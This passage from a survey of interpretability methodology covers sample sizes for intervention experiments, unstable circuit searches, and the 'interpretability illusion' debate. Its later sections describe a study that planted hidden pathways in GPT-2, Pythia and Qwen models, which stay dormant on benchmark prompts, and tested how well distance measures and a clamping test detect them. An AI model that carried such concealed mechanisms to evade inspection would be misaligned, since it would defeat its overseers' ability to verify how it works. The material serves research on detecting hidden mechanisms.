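Measuring probabilities greatly reduces the number of trials needed to detect a small effect. The interval for the cue effect implies a standard deviation of about 0.0026 per question, so detecting an effect of 0.00047 takes only about 240 questions. Detecting an equally small shift in agreement, from 50% to 50.047%, would take 9 million pairs. Eftekharizadeh also compared the written explanations, but at least 98.5% of those measurements were exactly zero because the edits almost never changed the text.

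A better choice of inputs can help even more. In the two-feature network, the weak feature agrees with the algorithm on every input where the dominant feature is neutral, and six successes out of six are enough to reject a success rate of 50%. A failed search is also more informative if the test has already detected something it should. For this reason, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran swaps at every layer and checked that the swaps succeeded in at least one layer and failed in the early layers, as expected.

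The experimenter must also fix the sample size in advance. One who checks after every hundred pairs and stops at the first significant result will report false effects more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses tests that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. It also treats a score as an average over a stated population of interventions, so choosing pairs differently can change the score's true value.

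### Audits near a threshold

The same law applies to a large effect if the claim about it is close to false. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied claims such as "some set of at most three components carries the answer in more than 90% of swaps". They proved that a procedure with error rate $\alpha$ that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

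$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^{*}}$$

trials. $D^{*}$ is the information that one trial provides, on average, against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. If the best set succeeds with probability $q$ and the threshold is $\tau$,

$$D^{*} = q\log\frac{q}{\tau}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\tau} \approx \frac{(q-\tau)^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}.$$

The gap $q-\tau$ replaces the effect $\delta$. Distinguishing 55% from 50% with a 5% error rate takes at least about 600 trials.

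He and colleagues tested their procedure on small recurrent networks that read a string of zeros and ones and output whether the number of ones is odd. They computed the success rate of every set of hidden units exactly, then simulated audits at 13 different gaps. The table gives five of these gaps.

| Gap above the 90% threshold | Theoretical minimum | Median trials used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
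| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |
| 0.25 points | 85,600 | 328,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadrupled the number of trials an audit needed. At the smallest gap, about a thousandth of a percentage point, an audit took 25 billion trials. Audits of 66 claims about six GPT-2 models showed the same relationship, and audits in both kinds of network took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of trials. These audits drew outcomes from tables of known results, so they confirm how many trials the procedure needs but reveal nothing new about the networks.

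In the language models in these audits, the number of interventions needed also had little to do with a component's importance. On the name-completion task, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small carried the answer in 90.5% of swaps, and confirming that this exceeded 90% took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In a model with the same architecture but a different random seed, two heads reached 96.3%, and confirmation took 528 interventions.

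He and colleagues then ran live audits on seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They predicted from a pilot experiment how many trials each claim would need, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. In 89% of these cases, the number of trials needed fell within the predicted range. A common shortcut did much worse in the GPT-2 models. If a researcher tests every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepts the claim when any set exceeds the threshold, a claim that is false by half a percentage point passes 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts it still passes 16% of the time, partly because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

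### Components near the inclusion line

Automated circuit searches score each connection in the network, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the connections that rank high enough. Many components fall near the threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the results vary.

In GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt, even when computed exactly. The standard deviation was often about half the mean, and with a fast approximation that uses gradients, it often exceeded the mean. By the formula above, deciding whether a connection's average score is 5% above the line takes about 780 prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean, and over 3,000 if it equals the mean.

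The researchers then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts from the original with replacement. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Circuits from fresh datasets or paraphrased prompts overlapped more, at about 0.8, so resampling may exaggerate the instability.

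Some parts of a circuit can be reliable even when the overlap is 0.56. For example, the overlap would be about 0.56 if 10 connections always appeared and 26 others each appeared half the time. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core with a changing periphery could explain their results. In that case, resampling would mostly affect minor contributors.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. Two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model has to supply a later year than the one in the prompt. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. On name completion the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but that result is less informative because no circuit in the comparison matched the model's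 answer on more than 31% of prompts.

Appearing in one published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on a component, if that component is near the cutoff for inclusion. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling reaches 0.8. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead scores each connection by the share of pruning settings in which it survives, so a borderline connection might get 0.5 rather than a yes or no. This score depends on which settings the researcher tries.

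*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) keeps a connection only if a confidence interval for its score clears a threshold. This is sensible, but the formula divides the spread between resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. Drawing more resamples from the same prompts therefore narrows the interval without adding data, so borderline connections can pass too easily.

### Whether a tiny effect belongs in the algorithm

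There is a good case for leaving an effect as small as the one in Llama-3.2-1B out of the algorithm. With enough trials, almost any component that connects to the output will have a statistically significant effect, so if significance were the only test, the contents of the algorithm would depend on how many trials the experimenter ran. Under the evidence standard, a null effect counts as practically zero if it is within 0.10 of zero, and the cue effect is about 200 times smaller than that. Large effects on a few questions are also unlikely, because a shift of more than about 5% of the cue's full effect on any one question would have made the interval wider than it was.

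But components with small individual effects can together form a decisive mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, He and colleagues found that the best single head carried the answer in only 7.2% of swaps, the best pair in 46.6%, and the best three in 90.5%. A researcher who discarded every head that scored below 10% alone would have discarded all three. Nobody has tested whether the cue's trace in Llama-3.2-1B combines with others in this way, since Eftekharizadeh edited one position at a time.

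The smallest effect that matters depends on what the algorithm is for, and researchers can choose it before they run the experiment. If 300 independent swaps of a feature never change the answer, they can conclude with 95% confidence that such swaps change it less than 1% of the time on inputs like those tested.

It seems right to leave 0.05% of the cue's effect at one position out of an account of how Llama-3.2-1B composes explanations. The same result is still evidence against the claim that the explanation makes no use of the cue, but it is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with edits of equal size.

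## Pathways that ordinary inputs never use

A swap can also lead an experimenter to make the reverse error of crediting a mechanism that contributes nothing on ordinary inputs. The error occurs when the swap activates a dormant pathway and the output changes as the candidate algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues explained how this happens in their 2023 paper on GPT-2 Small.

### Two directions that do nothing alone

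The construction starts with two perpendicular directions in a hidden vector. The first is disconnected, meaning its value differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value for every ordinary input. Swapping in the value from another ordinary input along either direction alone therefore doesn't change the output.

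A swap along the diagonal between them does have an effect. The two inputs differ along the diagonal because they differ in the disconnected direction. The swap then moves the hidden vector along the diagonal, which changes the dormant coordinate too. Let $d$ and $m$ be the disconnected and dormant directions, each of length 1, and let $W$ be the weights of the next step. The swap changes the result of that step by

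$$\tfrac12\,\big(d\cdot(h_c-h_b)\big)\,W m.$$

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. The table shows the result of replacing parts of the hidden vector in a run on 1 with the same parts from a run on 5.

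| Part swapped | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal gives the same output as the third unit, so the two have the same IIA. Swapping both of the first two units has no effect, because the dormant unit keeps its ordinary value of 0. The diagonal gets all of its effect from the dormant unit, whereas the direction that DAS selected in the two-feature network got most of its effect from a major contributor.

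### A direction in GPT-2 Small

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 neuron activations and combines them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 activation dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the name-completion task. They searched the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after it. They then split each learned direction into a connected and a disconnected part and swapped each part separately. No direction in the residual stream is fully disconnected, so there they counted as connected only what the three name-mover heads use to compute where to attend.

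| Part swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Name changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

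A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the other name on average. In the MLP, the learned direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, although that part does nothing alone. Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original preference. In the residual stream, the direction works nearly as well without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the model uses the residual-stream direction but not the MLP direction. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't encode anything the model has learned about names.

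They expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Some combination of neurons can write to almost any direction in the residual stream, which supplies the dormant part. The neurons also respond to the residual stream's contents, so some disconnected combination of them will usually vary with the feature.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

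Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common in MLPs but consider them facts about the geometry of networks, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. Ordinary inputs make hidden vectors vary in both connected and disconnected directions, so a real feature can have a disconnected part.

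To show this, Wu and colleagues applied the same decomposition to the third unit of the copying network, which both sides accept as the real mechanism. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so the real mechanism would also count as an illusion.

That result depends on the length of the connected part, which is only 0.45. The swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, so Makelov and colleagues rescaled their directions to that length. After rescaling, the swap gives the full output of 5. The connected part of the misleading diagonal also gives 5, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The copying network is therefore too small for this test to distinguish the two. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has up to 768 connected directions, so the same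 problem need not arise there.

The reply makes a stronger point about the scores. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, IIA was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they read the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a percentage reduction in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of a name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model behaves the same. The effect in GPT-2 Small is larger than that. The average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1.

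An experimenter who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction, but also some components that do contribute. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, each attention head in layer 8 had an IIA of 0% on its own, while the output of the whole attention layer had an IIA of about 48%.

The two groups also disagree about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect disappeared when they kept only the connected part of each direction. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could simply copy the other prompt's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

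Even so, the experiment helps explain why researchers had been able to change a fact by altering the weights of an MLP that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that in GPT-2 XL's middle layers, such an edit has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction, and that this direction depends on its disconnected part. An edit may legitimately create a new route to an answer, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

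One could also say that the MLP contains two mechanisms that always cancel on ordinary inputs, rather than none, because the sum and the difference of the disconnected and dormant directions would each affect the output alone. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible, because the cancellation would have to be almost exact and occur in many layers. The random-weights result supports them, since training can't have produced a cancellation there. But their argument assumes that an MLP is a meaningful unit of explanation. In the copying network, a rotation of the hidden units can make the misleading diagonal look like the working unit.

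### Hidden vectors that ordinary inputs don't produce

The diagonal swap works by creating a hidden vector that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions do this routinely. Suppose the hidden vectors for one class fill a disc of radius 1, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and so lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes avoids this problem completely.

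Grant and colleagues found the same in language models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered vectors were further from the ordinary ones than two sets of ordinary vectors were from each other.

They call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the claim is about. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a feature, it doesn't matter that a swap combines a value of 3 with other features that normally accompany a value of 8. A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't reveal.

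One example is a network that chooses class A if any of three units is active. Ordinary class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and the two class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes changes the answer to A for both class-B inputs. For one of them, the first unit becomes active, as it would for an ordinary class-A input. For the other, only the third unit becomes active, and no ordinary input activates that unit. Since the answer is the same, an experimenter has to look inside the network to notice the difference.

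The second case can also cause trouble later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra number supplied by the context. After the intervention, the network still answers A if this number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it answers C, which it wouldn't do for an ordinary input. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to Boundless DAS. The penalty pulls each altered vector towards the average of ordinary vectors that have the values the algorithm predicts. In the price-tagging experiment, a small penalty brought the vectors closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, directions trained with a version of this penalty also worked better on new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general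 method for distinguishing them.

### Planting hidden pathways

Testing such a method requires knowing which successful swaps used the wrong mechanism, and nobody knows this for an ordinary language model. So Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint from September, planted hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

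In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". A planted unit measures how far the hidden vector $x$ extends along a chosen direction $u$ in a later layer, and its activity is

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u\cdot x - b).$$

Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is exactly zero on all of those prompts and the model's answers don't change. The unit becomes active only if an intervention pushes the vector further along $u$ than any prompt does. Each modified model has 24 such units. Half of them push towards one of the two answers, and the other half push in a random direction.

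There are four kinds of pathway. The first adds new units, the second feeds extra activity into one existing neuron, and the third spreads extra activity over 64 neurons. All three push some individual units or neurons outside their ordinary range, so a test that checks each one separately can detect these pathways. The fourth spreads the activity over 128 neurons and keeps each within its ordinary range, so only the combination is unusual.

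Liu and Chen ran every intervention both with the pathways on and with them off. They attributed a success mainly to the pathways if the pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead over the alternative. They also recorded whether turning the pathways off flipped the answer, and used these flips to judge the detection methods.

### How often DAS used them

The table shows the percentage of successful swaps that ran mainly through planted pathways when DAS trained on the modified models. The ranges cover the three detectable kinds.

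| Model | Pronouns, detectable | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, detectable | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 17 | 0–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of the successes depended mainly on detectable pathways that ordinary prompts never activate. This isn't inevitable, since on the verb task DAS mostly used GPT-2 Small's strong signal for whether the subject is singular or plural. Liu and Chen made the pathways strong enough that going one standard deviation past a unit's threshold moved the logit difference by about 3. The percentages depend on that strength, so they don't indicate how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

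Liu and Chen also ran a search that excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions with the most variance. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 Small, this search still succeeded on 12 to 26% of examples with the detectable pathways, and every success relied mainly on those pathways. A researcher might have mistaken these successes for evidence of a second real mechanism.

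A penalty on unusual activity in later layers helped the ordinary search. For detectable pathways on GPT-2 Small's pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that depended on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped the restricted search much less. That search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

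### Distance from ordinary vectors

Liu and Chen found that distance from ordinary vectors was a poor sign that an altered vector had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success lies farther from ordinary vectors than a randomly chosen genuine one, with 0.5 being chance. They tried two distances, one to the nearest ordinary vector and one to a flat surface fitted to nearby ordinary vectors. On the pronoun task, both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary vectors than the genuine ones were. On the verb task, neither AUROC exceeded 0.62.

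Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to a vector can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the real mechanism often needs a larger change. This partly reflects how sensitive they made the pathways, and a weaker pathway might need a larger and more noticeable change. Still, an altered vector that looks ordinary isn't proof that a swap used the model's own mechanism.

### The clamping test

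Liu and Chen's own method checks the later layers instead. They first run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer. Then, for each group, they record the range that covers the middle 99.8% of each MLP neuron's values at the last token.

They then make the swap and note the model's answer and its logit difference, $L$. Next, they repeat the swap but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. They do this one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it. If the new logit difference is $L'$, the score is

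$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(L)\,(L-L')\big)}{\text{median } |L| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}.$$

Suppose the model's answer usually leads the alternative by 4 logits. After a swap, "she" leads "he" by 5, but with the neurons clamped, "he" leads by 1. Clamping removes 6 logits of support for "she", so the score is 6/4 = 1.5. If the swap had kept every neuron within its ordinary range, the score would have been zero. Harmless changes that never reach the later neurons also score zero.

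For the three detectable kinds, the clamping test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model and on both tasks. The new units are an easy case, because their ordinary range is zero and clamping switches them off. The other two kinds are a better test, but they still involve neurons outside their ordinary range, which is what the method detects. The exact scores may also be unreliable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the test's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

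The test did much worse on pathways that kept every neuron within its range. In the three larger models its AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70. In GPT-2 Small it was 0.94 on the verb task but only 0.54 on pronouns. Liu and Chen also tried to catch unusual combinations by moving each layer's activity towards similar activity from ordinary runs before clamping it. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. On pronouns, the AUROC was only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

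### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, without planted pathways. They flagged a success if its score was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than the model's typical lead for an answer. In GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes with ordinary interventions, including DAS.

They then excluded only one high-variance direction and the DAS direction from the search in Pythia-6.9B. The search succeeded 2,232 times, never exceeding the threshold. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions. These successes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from at most 36 trained searches, and successes from the same search are not independent. If those searches were a random sample, finding no problem in 36 would still be consistent with a problem in up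 to about 8% of all searches.

Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. On the verb task, about 30% of successes exceeded the threshold (49 of 154 when the restricted search excluded one high-variance direction, and 47 of 155 when it excluded four), compared with 12 to 14% on pronouns. Ordinary prompts also activate the neurons involved, but the swaps had pushed them outside their ordinary range.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't switch off an unknown pathway to check. Clamping can also make later layers compensate, which would distort the score. All of the flagged cases came from one layer at the last token, where each setting had only three trained searches, so the 30% figure could reflect the peculiarities of a few directions.

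The low rates in the other models do not rule out hidden pathways either. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the detectable kinds but at most 2.6% for the in-range kind. The threshold can also miss a weak pathway that narrowly decides an answer. If a swap makes the model prefer "she" by 0.5 logits and clamping makes it prefer "he" by 0.5, the pathway has decided the answer. But the change is 1 logit, so with a typical lead of 4 logits the score is 0.25, far below the threshold.
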